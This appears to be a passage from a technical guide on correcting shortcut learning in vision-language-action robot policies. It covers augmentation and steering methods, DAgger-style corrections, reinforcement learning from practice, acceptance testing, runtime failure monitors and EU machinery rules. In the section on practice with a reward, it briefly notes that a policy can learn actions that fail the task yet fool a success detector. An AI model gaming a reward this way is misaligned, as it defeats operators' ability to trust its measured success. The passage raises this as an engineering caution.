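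DILL handles reworded instructions very poorly. It succeeded in only 2.9% of these trials in LIBERO-Plus, compared with 70.5% for OpenVLA-OFT. A plant using DILL would have to word the instruction for a job exactly the same way every time.

### PerturBot: changing the examples instead of the loss

The PerturBot method of Liu and colleagues keeps the ordinary loss. It adds recordings of random movements and failures to the training data, which reduced empty lifts. It also adds detailed descriptions to the demonstrations and edits the wrist camera's pictures.

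Their reasoning starts from how much the evidence e adds about a decision d when the policy already has the shortcut s:

I(d; e | s) = I(d; e) − R

R is the information that the shortcut duplicates. In the two-tray example, the instruction provides 1 bit about the job and the tray duplicates 0.71 bits of it, so the instruction adds only 0.29 bits to what the tray already provides. Useful new examples either reduce the duplication or make the evidence easier to use.

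To stop the most prominent object from always being the target, a program pastes an extra object into the wrist camera's picture, away from the path of the grasp so that the recorded movement remains correct. To make the target easier to identify, an image-and-text model expands an instruction such as "pick up the mug" into a description of the mug's colour and position and how the hand grasps it.

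Liu and colleagues tested π0.5 on a physical robot that had to put a named object into a named container, with 50 new arrangements:

| Training | Success | Diverted by an object near the wrist camera |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42% | 68% |
| Twice as many ordinary demonstrations | 48% | 66% |
| Extra objects in wrist pictures only | 52% | 36% |
| Detailed descriptions only | 54% | 62% |
| Random and failed movements only | 56% | 64% |
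| All three | 84% | 20% |

With 50 trials each, the differences between the three separate additions could be due to chance, but the improvement from all three together is too large for that. Success was only 40% when the program pasted objects anywhere, including in the path of the grasp. An example with an object in that path was wrong, because the recorded movement would have hit the object.

PerturBot addresses kinds of shortcut that Liu and colleagues had identified in advance. It does not change the tray's colour, so it would be a poor choice for the two-tray cell unless the engineer added that edit. It would be much more suitable for a cell where the robot often grabs the nearest part instead of the requested one.

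### Steering a fine-tuned model back to its instruction

Fine-tuning a pretrained VLA on one job sometimes makes it stop following instructions it could follow before. Huang, Shao and colleagues (2026) call this *lock-in* in *Breaking Lock-In*. For example, after fine-tuning on 80 demonstrations of putting the right-hand cup in a box, π0.5 kept going to the right-hand cup when told to take the left-hand one.

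Their method, DeLock, has one part that works during fine-tuning and one that works while the robot is running. During fine-tuning, it adds a penalty for changing the vision encoder:

L = L_action + λ ‖θ_v − θ_v(pretrained)‖²

θ_v stands for the encoder's parameters. The aim is to preserve what the encoder learned about objects and positions in pretraining, while the rest of the model learns the new movement.

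When the robot is running, the program calculates each step of the flow-matching process twice, once with the new instruction and once with the instruction from fine-tuning. It then exaggerates the difference:

v = v_old + w ( v_new − v_old )

Suppose the gripper would move 10 mm to the right under the old instruction and 6 mm to the right under the new one. The new instruction shortens the movement but doesn't change its direction. With w at 3, the result is 10 + 3 × (6 − 10) = −2, so the gripper moves 2 mm to the left. With w at 1, it would move 6 mm to the right.

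Huang and colleagues tested seven fine-tuned policies on instructions that fine-tuning hadn't covered, with 20 trials each. Three of the tasks changed only which objects the robot had to use. The other four required it to go to a different place, such as another cup, plate or door.

| Method | Different object (60 trials) | Different place (80 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging the fine-tuned and pretrained parameters | 15% | 4% |
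| DeLock without the encoder penalty | 30% | 0% |
| DeLock without the correction at run time | 83% | 0% |
| DeLock with a completely fixed encoder | 72% | 31% |
| Full DeLock | 92% | 64% |

Preserving the encoder was enough for most changes of object, but changes of place also needed the correction at run time. If a policy ignores its instruction completely, v_new equals v_old, and the correction has no effect at any value of w.

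The tests measured whether the robot followed new instructions in the same scenes, and didn't include a crossed visual cue. An engineer could try DeLock in the two-tray cell by using "right" as the old instruction whenever the robot receives "left", but nobody has shown that this overcomes a tray cue. Liu and colleagues compared PerturBot with negative guidance, another run-time correction, which raised success only from 42% to 46%.

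Other kinds of steering change how a robot moves instead of its goal. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) found internal units in OpenVLA associated with words such as "fast" and "slow". Activating the "fast" units produced movements about 28% larger on average than activating the "slow" ones. This might help with a robot that moves too abruptly, but not with one that goes to the wrong fixture.

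### What the engineer has to know beforehand

| Method | Does the engineer need to know the cue? | Does each recording need a job label? |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO or reweighting | Yes, its value in every recording | Yes |
| Last-layer retraining | Yes, to collect a balanced set | Yes |
| Penalty on marked regions | Yes, its place in the image | No, beyond the usual answer or instruction |
| Task scrubbing | Not for the training, but for the tests that set w | Yes |
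| DILL | Only the kind of visual change | No, beyond the usual instruction |
| PerturBot | Only the kind of shortcut | No, but it needs accurate descriptions of the movements |
| DeLock | No | No, but it needs the old and new instructions |

In the two-tray cell, the engineer knows the cue and can record more of the rare pairings. Forty new recordings, split evenly between the two rare groups, would bring each group to 25 demonstrations. Reweighting would then count each of those demonstrations 3.8 times instead of 19, and the policy would have more varied examples to learn from.

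Task scrubbing makes more sense if every tray in the existing recordings matched its job and no new recordings can be made. It could also act on a visual cue that nobody has identified, but the engineer would then have no crossed test for choosing w. Reusing a value from another cell would be risky, since the best w for SmolVLA with the older backbone was 1 in LIBERO and 0.175 in RoboTwin.

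## Correcting the robot by intervention and practice

An engineer can also put the robot to work and train it on the results. Either a person corrects the robot's mistakes and the corrections become training data, or the robot practises and training favours the attempts that succeeded. With both methods, the robot can learn only from situations it meets, which limits how well they can correct a wrong cue.

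### DAgger

A policy soon drifts into situations that appear in none of its demonstrations. Ross and colleagues, who explained how these errors compound, also proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Record demonstrations and train a first policy on them.
2. Run the policy.
3. Have an expert give the right action for each situation the policy reaches.
4. Add these examples to all the earlier data.
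5. Train a new policy on the whole collection and go back to step 2. After several rounds, keep the policy that does best in tests.

In the early rounds, the expert can control the robot part of the time, because a poor policy gets into many situations that a better one would never reach.

The benefit shows in how errors grow with the length of the task:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

J and T have the same meaning as in the bound for plain imitation, where the last term was T²ε. Here ε is the probability of a wrong choice in the situations that the policy itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to J if the expert takes every action afterwards. With ε at 0.1% and u at 3, the last term of DAgger's bound rises from 0.3 for 100 steps to 0.6 for 200, while the last term for plain imitation rises from 10 to 40. This comparison slightly favors DAgger, because the situations a policy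 reaches itself are more varied, which makes the same ε harder to achieve.

The improvement depends on whether the expert can recover from the robot's mistake. If the gripper is 3 mm off, the expert can correct it in a step or two. If the robot drops the part on the floor, the rest of the job may be lost, in which case u is close to T and the bound is no better than before.

### Letting the operator take over

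People find step 3 difficult. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that people get no feedback when they can't see their steering take effect. If control keeps switching between the person and the policy, the steering seems to lag and the person overcorrects. In their human-gated version, the person watches, takes over when the robot gets into an unsafe situation, steers it back to safety and then returns control to the policy. Only the recovery goes into the training data.

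The test task was to drive a car that had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. Every method started with 10,000 recorded actions and received up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, the human-gated version learned faster and more steadily than the original DAgger, which became unstable in the later rounds, when the policy was in control more of the time.

On robot arms, operators take over in several ways. *Pixel-UMI* (2026) uses virtual-reality controllers. In *Compliant Residual DAgger* (2025), the operator holds a handle and pushes the robot while the policy keeps running. *ReDex* (2026) lets a person guide one finger of a robot hand while the policy moves the others. Collecting 30 usable recordings of turning a block over this way took 2.4 minutes of human time, compared with 13.2 minutes for full guidance by hand. At Neuromeka, Kim and colleagues needed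 5 such recordings for cable insertion and 14 for soldering.

The robot can jerk when an operator takes over, because the operator's hand is rarely in the same pose as the robot's. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) describes a gradual shift to the operator's commands over two seconds. If a finger joint is at 40 degrees and the operator's command is 60, the joint receives a command of 50 degrees after one second. The training data still record 60 degrees, because the policy should learn the operator's movement.

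Someone also has to watch each robot constantly. *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026) describes a method that instead calls the operator when the measured forces differ from the predicted ones, so one person can supervise several robots. This suits a jammed plug, but it would probably miss a part that the robot places gently in the wrong fixture.

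### Practice with a reward

In reinforcement learning, the robot attempts the task, each attempt receives a *reward*, and training makes the actions from the better attempts more likely. The reward is often just 1 for success and 0 for failure, as judged by a person or a success detector. *PAKT* (2026), for example, gives a reward of 1 when a detector's estimated probability of success exceeds 0.85. However, a policy may learn actions that fail at the task but that the detector classifies as success.

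Practice normally starts from a policy that has already learned from demonstrations, because random movements would take too long to succeed and might break something. In HIL-SERL, a method that *UniIntervene++* (2026) uses for comparison, an operator supplies corrective actions while the robot practises, which takes a lot of labour. *UniIntervene* (2026) reports that training a model to make most of the interventions reduced human interventions by 57% and raised average success by 8.6%. According to *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), such methods need at least an hour of training to reach a workable policy.

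#### Physical Intelligence: learning from successes and failures

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe how the American company Physical Intelligence trains a VLA on its own attempts:

1. Run the policy. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure and sometimes takes over to correct it.
2. Train a second network, the *value function*, to predict from the images and the instruction how many steps remain until success. A failed attempt counts as a very long one.
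3. Calculate the *advantage* of each action, which is how much better things went than the value function predicted.
4. Retrain the policy on all the attempts, adding the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to its input. When the robot works, the input contains the positive label.

If V is minus the predicted number of remaining steps, the advantage over N steps is

A = V(after) − V(before) − N

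Suppose the value function predicts 100 remaining steps, and 10 steps later it predicts 80. The advantage is 100 − 80 − 10 = 10, so the robot is ten steps ahead of the first prediction. If the second prediction is 95 instead, the advantage is −5, so the robot is five steps behind. Labels based on the advantage let the policy learn from poor attempts without imitating them when it runs the task. Human corrections always get the positive label.

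Two rounds of 300 attempts at folding T-shirts and shorts, all without corrections, raised the success rate above 90% and the number of items folded per hour by 50%. In a factory, the robot assembled cardboard boxes for packaging, with 600 attempts without corrections and 360 with corrections in each round. Output per hour fell after the first round but was double its starting level after the second. The robot then folded and labelled the boxes within ten minutes in about 90% of attempts. All these results were reported by the company itself.

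In one experiment, a robot often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down when it started from a certain layout. The researchers began every practice attempt from that layout, and after two rounds of 600 attempts the robot succeeded 97% of the time, with no human corrections. The experiment is especially relevant to wrong cues because the researchers knew how to trigger the fault, though they didn't establish that a wrong cue had caused it.

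#### RL-100: a thousand successes in a thousand trials

Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RL-100*, trained robots on eight tasks, including pouring, unscrewing a nut and folding towels and boxes. In all but one task, a person pressed a key to reward a success. Training had three stages:

| Stage | Episodes | Hours | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating demonstrations | 804 | 12.5 | 67.8% |
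| Training on recorded batches of the robot's attempts | 3,965 | 45.3 | 91.8% |
| Updating the policy during practice | 3,037 | 39.5 | 100% |

The first success rate is for a comparison policy trained only by imitation. Most of the improvement came in the second stage, which needs less supervision and tuning on the robot than the third. In both practice stages, the training method limits how much a single update can change the policy, which makes a sudden collapse in performance less likely.

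The 1,000 successes come from two versions of the policies. One computes each movement in several steps and succeeded in all 450 trials. The other computes it in a single step and succeeded in all 550 trials, 250 of which were towel folding. Most tasks had only 50 trials per version, and by the 3/n rule, 50 successes without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%. The total of 1,000 therefore doesn't show that every task is 99.7% reliable.

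The robot succeeded less often in conditions it hadn't trained on. Its success rate averaged 90% across six such conditions, including different surfaces and shapes, and fell to 80% when the researchers put unfamiliar objects in the way during a pushing task.

#### Factory results from 2026

何 (2026), in *机器人连续6天工厂作业直播，作业成功率达99.99%！*, reports that G2 robots from the Chinese company AgiBot worked on a production line for over 64 hours in June, handled 17,625 units and succeeded 99.99% of the time. OKdiario's *China pone robots a trabajar durante 6 días consecutivos* attributes the 99.99% figure to AgiBot and gives a count of 64,828 tasks. The rate would mean about two failures if it refers to units, or about six if it refers to tasks.

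How much practice contributed is unclear. In a press release about an earlier stage of the project, AGIBOT (2026) credits reinforcement learning together with simulation and on-device software. Chip.pl's *Robot awansował z praktykanta. Tylko jeden punkt dzieli robota Xiaomi od człowieka* (2026) reports that Xiaomi's robot improved from 90.2% to 98% at feeding nuts in a car plant between March and July, but the company hasn't explained how it counted attempts or how often people stepped in. Stevens's *Data centers to factory floors* (2026) reports that Walden Robotics also has robots in production that it says keep learning. The experiments by Amin, Lei and their colleagues are better evidence that practice works, because they compare policies before and after it.

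### What practice does to a wrong cue

Suppose the shortcut policy from the two-tray cell runs on a line where every tray matches its job. It always chooses the right fixture, so the operator never corrects that choice, and DAgger collects no examples that contradict the tray rule. The policy can therefore still rely on the tray after a year of practice.

If 5% of the trays are crossed, 1,000 cycles yield about 50 corrections. Their effect depends on what else the engineer saves. Human-gated DAgger, as Kelly and colleagues designed it, keeps only the corrections, while *Pixel-UMI* keeps complete runs, including the policy's own actions. If the engineer also keeps the uncorrected cycles, the 200 original demonstrations grow like this:

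| Added after 1,000 cycles | Matching tray | Crossed tray | Tray rule correct | Information from the tray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 190 | 10 | 95% | 0.71 bits |
| 50 corrections | 190 | 60 | 76% | 0.20 bits |
| 50 corrections and 950 ordinary cycles | 1,140 | 60 | 95% | 0.71 bits |

In the last row, the tray predicts the job just as well as before. The policy may still improve, because sixty exceptions are harder to memorise than ten, but the engineer loses most of the benefit of the corrections.

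The share of corrections in the training data also matters. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* draws a fixed share of every training batch from the newest corrections. If that share were 80% here, the tray rule would be right in only 19% of the examples. The opposite rule, right for blue and left for grey, would be correct in 81% and could become the new shortcut. With a share of about half, the tray would provide almost no information.

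Counting corrections also overstates their value, because the operator takes over when the gripper is already heading for the wrong fixture. The recording therefore doesn't show the right choice at the tray, and a policy trained on it might still go to the wrong fixture first and then turn round. The engineer can avoid this by moving the arm back to the tray before the correction begins.

These conclusions follow from the way the methods work. None of the robot studies described here measured a shortcut rate before and after practice.

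#### When the reward can't correct the choice

Reinforcement learning can also fail to correct the wrong cue. If all the trays match, the robot gets the same reward whether it follows the tray or the instruction, so training doesn't favour the instruction. If 5% are crossed, following the instruction could bring more reward, but the robot has to try the right fixture before training can reinforce that choice. If it tries the right fixture in 1% of crossed cycles, the chance that it never does so in 50 crossed cycles is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%.

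In Amin and colleagues' method, the value function could also hide the mistake. It receives the same images and instruction, so it may learn that a left-fixture job with a grey tray usually fails, and predict a poor result from the start. When the robot goes to the wrong fixture, the result is no worse than predicted, so the advantage is close to zero. A human correction would help because it shows the right movement and automatically gets a positive label.

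Research on language models partly supports these inferences. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found that practice with a sparse reward couldn't take a model beyond the limits of its starting point, but a sufficiently detailed and accurate reward could. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave language models tasks in which irrelevant cues usually appeared when a certain tool, such as web search, was needed. After reinforcement learning, unnecessary use of the tool in response to the cue rose by as much as 39%, but only when the model had already learned to use the tool reliably. A robot that is already good at placing parts could be at similar risk, but nobody has shown this.

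The T-shirt experiment suggests that the engineer could assign trays at random during practice, so that about 500 of 1,000 cycles are crossed instead of 50. Corrections are useful here because the policy may otherwise never try the right fixture. For a cue the engineer already knows about, recording 40 crossed demonstrations is quicker than waiting for 40 corrections, which would take about 800 ordinary cycles. The wait also gets longer as the policy improves and makes fewer mistakes to correct.

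### New cues from the corrections

Corrections can also introduce new cues. In *KineDex* (2025), a person demonstrates a task by guiding the robot hand directly, and the front camera films the person's body too. The paper shows that this causes problems when the trained policy runs alone, because the person is no longer in the images. To fix this, the method removes the person from each training frame and fills in the background.

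Corrections could also teach the robot a wrong cue, though this is an inference. If a hand is visible on the arm whenever the robot turns away from the tray's usual fixture, the policy may learn to turn only when a hand is in view. The robot would then do well during supervised practice and fail as soon as the operator left. Steering from outside the camera's view avoids this. If that isn't possible, the operator can also hold the arm during ordinary cycles without changing its path, so that the hand no longer predicts a turn.

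Kelly and colleagues also note that human experts have access to information that is missing from the policy's input. If the operator reads the job from a screen that the robot can't see, and the written instruction is sometimes out of date, the input gives the policy no sound basis for imitating the correction, and the policy may learn to rely on another cue.

Poor corrections can also do harm. *ReDex* found that excessive or badly timed interventions can push a robot hand into situations that its policy never trained on. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* adjusts how closely the policy should follow operators, because their skill and confidence vary from one situation to another. Amin and colleagues label corrections as positive automatically, without accounting for this variation.

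Staged failures, like those used for the recovery episodes in *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task*, may also teach the policy a wrong cue, although the Siemens team didn't measure this effect. For example, if every staged failure began with the gripper unusually high, the policy might recover only from that height. DAgger removes this difference between staged and real failures by letting the policy make its own mistakes.

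### Forgetting earlier skills

Training only on the latest corrections could make a policy worse at what it did well before. This is an inference from a related effect, the lock-in that DeLock addresses, which researchers have demonstrated after ordinary fine-tuning. Several teams still take precautions. Amin and colleagues restart every round from the original pretrained model and train it on all the data for the task, which they found useful for avoiding drift. *Pixel-UMI* also keeps the earlier data, but trains a new policy from scratch.

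An engineer who can't get the original training data can instead use the method in *Compliant Residual DAgger*, which adds a small model to adjust the existing policy's movements. If the existing policy stays unchanged, it keeps its earlier skills but also its wrong cue. In the two-tray cell, the added model would have to counteract the tray's influence every time a crossed tray arrived, and it would need enough crossed examples to learn when to do so.

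## Confirming that a correction worked and still holds

Suppose the engineer in the two-tray cell has recorded 40 demonstrations of the rare pairings, retrained the policy and watched it carry a part from a grey tray to the left fixture. The policy may still have moved on to another cue or become worse at its ordinary work. An acceptance procedure can check for this before the robot goes back into production:

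1. Freeze one version of the policy, together with the image-processing software and the wording of the instructions, and write down the pass marks.
2. Repeat the crossed tests on fresh trials.
3. Cross the cues that the correction didn't target, first one at a time and then together.
4. Compare ordinary success with that of the old policy.
5. Repeat the training with several random seeds and test each result.
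6. Keep the tests and run them after every later update.

### Why the trials have to be fresh

Engineers usually run some crossed trials while choosing between versions of a policy, and the winner's score in those trials tends to be higher than its true success rate. Suppose five versions each have a true success rate of 80% in crossed trials, and each is tested 20 times. The best score will be about 18 out of 20 on average, even though the expected score for every version is 16. New trials of the chosen version don't have this bias.

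The tests should also use new starting positions. If the operator recorded the extra demonstrations at the 20 marks used in the tests, the policy could pass by memorising what to do there. As in the original crossed tests, the number of trials depends on the failure rate the plant can accept.

Liu and colleagues point out that a higher success rate can't show whether a policy now uses the relevant evidence or just follows its shortcut more consistently. Their offline measure of shortcut reliance therefore also requires the action to change when that evidence changes. A policy that ignores both the tray and the instruction would pass a test that changed only the tray. Testing all four pairings of job and tray shows whether the action changes with the job but not with the tray.

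### When one shortcut replaces another

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built a set of pictures to test what happens when training data contain two misleading cues. Each picture shows a car and another object against a background, and the model has to classify the car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. In the training pictures, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time, independently of each other.

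The table shows accuracy on the usual mix of pictures and how many percentage points it drops when one or both cues don't match the car. Group DRO, which trains on whichever group has the highest loss, needs a label for each cue it is supposed to correct.

| Training | Usual mix | Background contradicts | Object contradicts | Both contradict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.8% | −14.6 | −11.3 | −68.5 |
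| Group DRO, background labelled | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labelled | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labelled | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |

Correcting the background cue more than doubled the damage from a misleading object, and correcting the object cue doubled the damage from a misleading background. An engineer who tested only the corrected cue would have approved both models. Reversing both cues together would also have shown an improvement, so the engineer has to reverse the other cue by itself to find the increased damage.

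The first row shows why it isn't enough to test with one cue reversed at a time either. The other cue still points to the right answer, so a model trained the ordinary way seems to have a moderate problem. When both cues are reversed, that model gets most pictures wrong.

The same thing could happen in the two-tray cell if the lamp also matched the job 95% of the time, independently of the tray. Giving the rare trays more weight would reduce the tray's information about the job from 0.71 bits to zero, but the lamp would still provide 0.71 bits, so training would favor using the lamp as much as before. The original data would help little, because only one demonstration in 400 would have both an unusual tray and an unusual lamp, and a set of 200 would have about a 60% chance of containing none.

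Li and colleagues also proposed a remedy that trains several last layers, each on pictures with one kind of cue altered. Another small classifier estimates which alteration a new picture resembles and weights the layers accordingly. This reduced the losses to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. The method doesn't need a label for every picture, but the engineer has to know which kinds of cue to alter.

#### Evidence since 2023

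Newer work suggests that the problem persists. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) used artificial data for which the correct weights were known. Penalising a known shortcut made the model rely on the remaining features instead, which helps only if those features are sound. The penalties also worked less well when the shortcut correlated strongly with the other features. In that case, one common penalty, which favours using few features, put all the weight on the shortcut.

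*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) considers training on edited examples. If the edits cover every way the shortcuts can vary, the model learns to depend only on the relevant features. The paper leaves open how shortcut reliance changes when the edits miss some cues or the program that checks the edits makes mistakes. A factory usually faces this uncertainty, because nobody can be sure that the list of cues is complete.

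Something similar can happen when people correct language models with instructions. In *Beacon* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B was too easily swayed by emotional wording. After it was instructed to disregard such wording, its accuracy fell from 88.0% to 78.7%, the original kind of error remained, and a new kind made up 31% of the errors. The parallel is distant because the correction involved no retraining.

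There is only indirect evidence that correcting one cue can make a robot rely on another. Liu and colleagues observe that most corrections for VLAs address one kind of variation, such as appearance or language, and this kind of narrow correction is how the image classifiers came to rely on a different cue. The DILL policy no longer followed the camera angle, but it almost never succeeded when the instruction was reworded. It might have become dependent on exact wording, but nobody has shown that the correction caused this. Testing a cue that the correction didn't target takes an afternoon, so an engineer can do it before the question is settled.

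### Ordinary success, without a combined score

A correction can remove a shortcut and still leave a robot that drops more parts. Kim's ROBOGATE gives a useful set of limits for ordinary work, all of which a policy has to meet at once:

| Measure | Limit |
|---|---|
| Successful grasps | At least 92% |
| Average cycle time | At most 1.1 times the baseline |
| Collisions | None |
| Dropped objects | At most 3% |
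| Missed grasps | At most 1.2 times the baseline rate |

The old policy's results in familiar pairings can serve as the baseline for a corrected policy. A plant whose robot already succeeds 99% of the time should set a stricter limit than 92%.

ROBOGATE also calculates a combined score from 0 to 100, but Kim's results show that it is a poor basis for approval. The fine-tuned GR00T model scored 49 without completing any of its 68 tasks, because it moved quickly and never hit anything. In the same way, a gain in cycle time could offset a loss in crossed trials in a combined score.

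Detecting a small loss in performance before production takes many trials. An engineer needs about 430 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success rate from 95% to 90% with a standard test. Forty trials of each will reveal only a serious loss, so engineers have to monitor production to find smaller ones.

### What several seeds can show

The evidence for or against a corrected model comes from tests on the exact set of parameters the plant will run. Training with other random seeds tests whether the same recipe will work again when the engineer next retrains. It may not, since Gerigk and colleagues claim only that task scrubbing "often" eliminates visual shortcuts, and one of their three π0.5 runs kept its shortcut.

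Three successful training runs don't show that a recipe is reliable. A recipe that fails with one seed in three still has a (2/3)³, or about 30%, chance of succeeding in all three runs, and it takes eight runs to bring that chance below 5%. Few plants will train a large VLA eight times, so they should run the crossed tests after every retraining, even if only the seed has changed. If the engineer uses crossed trials to pick the best seed, they should also test the chosen policy in new trials.

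### Keeping the tests for later updates

An update can bring a fault back even if it leaves the policy unchanged. In the inspection study, a new program for shrinking the photographs made the defect detector unreliable. New camera firmware, a different crop or a reworded instruction can therefore justify a new test.

A short test is enough after a minor software change, because a shortcut that has come back at full strength will show up in the first five crossed trials. New parameters require the full procedure. The plant also has to keep the test materials. If it switches to blue trays, it should store a few grey ones so that it can still run the old test a year later.

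Over many updates, engineers will tend to choose whatever does well on the stored tests, which brings back the bias from choosing among versions. Changing the starting positions each time reduces this bias, and so does holding back a few pairings that only the person who approves the update may use.

### Detecting failures while the robot works

A *runtime monitor* tracks the robot during each job and raises an alarm when the job seems to be going wrong. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes a monitor called Sentinel, which makes two checks at the same time.

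One checks whether the policy is consistent with itself. Each time the policy predicts an action chunk, part of the chunk covers the same moments as the previous one. The program samples a batch of possible chunks at both times and measures how much the overlapping parts differ. If the policy planned to pass an obstacle on the left and a moment later plans to pass it on the right, the difference is large. The program adds up the differences during the job:

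η = Σ D(previous prediction, new prediction)

D is a statistical distance between the two batches, and the monitor raises an alarm when η exceeds a threshold. The other check uses an image-and-text model to assess whether the robot is making progress, based on the video so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, so this check suits failures that develop slowly.

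#### False alarms

Agia sets the threshold so that 95% of recorded successful runs stay below it. For new runs under the same conditions, this should keep the false-alarm rate at about 5% if there are enough recordings. With only ten, about one new successful run in eleven will exceed even a threshold set at the highest recorded score, because each of the eleven runs is equally likely to have the highest score. By the same reasoning, a false-alarm rate of 1% requires at least 99 successful recordings.

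In a test on a physical robot pushing a chair under a table, the Sentinel monitor, calibrated on ten recordings, detected all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. That false alarm rate would be hard to accept in a factory. If a cell fails once in 100 cycles and the monitor wrongly stops 10% of the successful cycles, the operator gets about ten false alarms for every real one.

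*Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that receives the camera images and the policy's planned movements. A *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen next, uses these to compute a compact description of what the cameras should see if the robot carries out the plan. Another network takes the sequence of these descriptions and outputs a failure score between 0 and 1. It learns from complete runs labelled only as successes or failures, so nobody has to mark the moment when a run went wrong.

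The alarm threshold changes over the course of the job:

δ_t = μ_t + q σ_t

μ_t is the average score of successful runs at time t, σ_t describes how much those scores vary, and q sets the false-alarm rate. If μ_t is 0.2, σ_t is 0.05 and q is 3, the threshold at time t is 0.35.

In simulation, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs not flagged was 94% for tasks of about 250 steps, but 78% for household tasks averaging more than 8,000 steps. For the household tasks, Zhang and colleagues used cross-validation results to choose a setting that permits false alarms in 20% of successful runs, so the 78% may be slightly optimistic. On physical robots, the AUROC ranged from 79% to 93%. A version that judged each moment separately scored between 50% and 59%, little better than guessing, so the monitor evidently needs the history of the run.

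Both methods control false alarms only while production resembles the calibration runs, and a corrected policy may move differently from the old one. A Foresight monitor trained on runs of π0.5 worked well on ACT, with an AUROC of 94%, but one trained on ACT reached only 56% on π0.5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that π0.5 sometimes recovers from mistakes, and that a monitor trained on ACT may classify those runs as failures. The engineer should therefore recalibrate the monitor after each correction, and retrain it if its alarms no longer match the real failures.

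#### Warning time

Neither study shows how much time an operator would have to prevent a failure. Agia writes that Sentinel detects failures as they occur and doesn't aim to predict them. In the chair task, the alarm came 9.6 seconds into the run on average, but calculating the warning time would also require knowing when the failure became unavoidable. Zhang and colleagues show examples of alarms before the end of a failed run, but don't measure how early the alarms usually come. Their calculation takes 184 milliseconds on a high-end graphics card, which fits between two action chunks but may be too slow for a robot that has to react quickly.

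#### Why a steady mistake is hard to detect

A robot that follows the wrong cue may move smoothly to the wrong fixture. Its successive predictions agree, so a consistency check can miss the error. In Agia's simulated tests, the check caught only 44% of such failures. Adding an image-and-text model raised the detection rate to 93%, but also raised the false-alarm rate by seven percentage points.

Foresight also doesn't receive the instruction, which limits its use in the two-tray cell. A trip from a blue tray to the left fixture looks the same whether the order was "left" or "right", so a monitor that receives only images and movements can't tell whether the trip is a mistake. Sentinel's image-and-text model receives the task, but it might make its own errors. A simpler solution is to put a sensor in each fixture and compare its signal with the job in the plant's order system. That check doesn't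 depend on the tray's colour or on anything the policy has learned.

### Choosing a threshold for the success rate

Kim recommends that a plant also track the success rate over the last 100 cycles, with a warning if it falls by 5% and a critical alarm if it falls by 10%. Kim offers this as a guideline and doesn't report a test of its false alarms, but they are easy to estimate. If a robot's true success rate is p, the rate over n cycles varies by chance with a standard deviation of

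√( p(1 − p)/n )

For 100 cycles, this is 1 percentage point at a success rate of 99% and 3 points at 90%. In the table, the 5% means 5 percentage points, and the chance of a false warning is for a single block of 100 cycles. The last column shows how many failures in a block should trigger a warning if the plant wants to keep that chance below 0.1%.

| Normal success rate | Standard deviation | Chance of a false warning | Failures to wait for |
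|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.0 points | 0.05% | 6 |
| 95% | 2.2 points | 2.8% | 14 |
| 90% | 3.0 points | 7.3% | 21 |

At 99%, the rule almost never gives a false warning. At 90%, a cell that runs 1,000 cycles a day, checked in ten separate blocks, has about a 53% chance of at least one false warning each day. A moving window is worse because it gives a result after every cycle instead of ten times a day. Operators who get a false warning every other day will probably learn to ignore the warnings.

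The same rule is too lenient for a robot that rarely fails. If its success rate falls from 99% to 97%, failures have tripled, but a block of 100 cycles will trigger the warning only about 8% of the time. A window of 1,000 cycles would detect such a slow decline much better, and the plant can also keep a short window to catch sudden faults.

Kim's monitor groups results by job so that the overall average doesn't hide a problem with one product. The plant should also record the value of any known cue in every cycle. Suppose 20 of 1,000 cycles have a crossed tray and the robot gets all 20 wrong. Overall success falls by only about two points, a smaller drop than Kim's threshold, but a separate count for crossed trays shows 20 failures in 20 attempts.

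The plant can also monitor the cue. If grey trays start to arrive with left-fixture jobs, the shortcut is no longer harmless, and the engineer can run a crossed test before failures accumulate. All these counts depend on the accuracy of the success detector, so the plant has to keep checking the detector too.

### Machinery rules and robot safety standards

In the EU, Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery is due to replace the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It covers machines with "self-evolving" behaviour, which continues to change as the machine learns. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that could foreseeably arise from this change, and the control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. If a self-evolving machine-learning system performs a safety function, such as stopping the arm when a person approaches, an independent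 body must take part in the assessment.

A policy that an engineer retrains and then freezes doesn't evolve by itself, but the update may still count as a *substantial modification*. This is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer didn't plan for, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that requires new protective measures. A company that makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machinery. In the two-tray cell, retraining on new demonstrations of the same two jobs would probably not qualify if the fence and speed limits remain adequate. An update might qualify if it makes the arm swing faster or carry parts over an area where people work.

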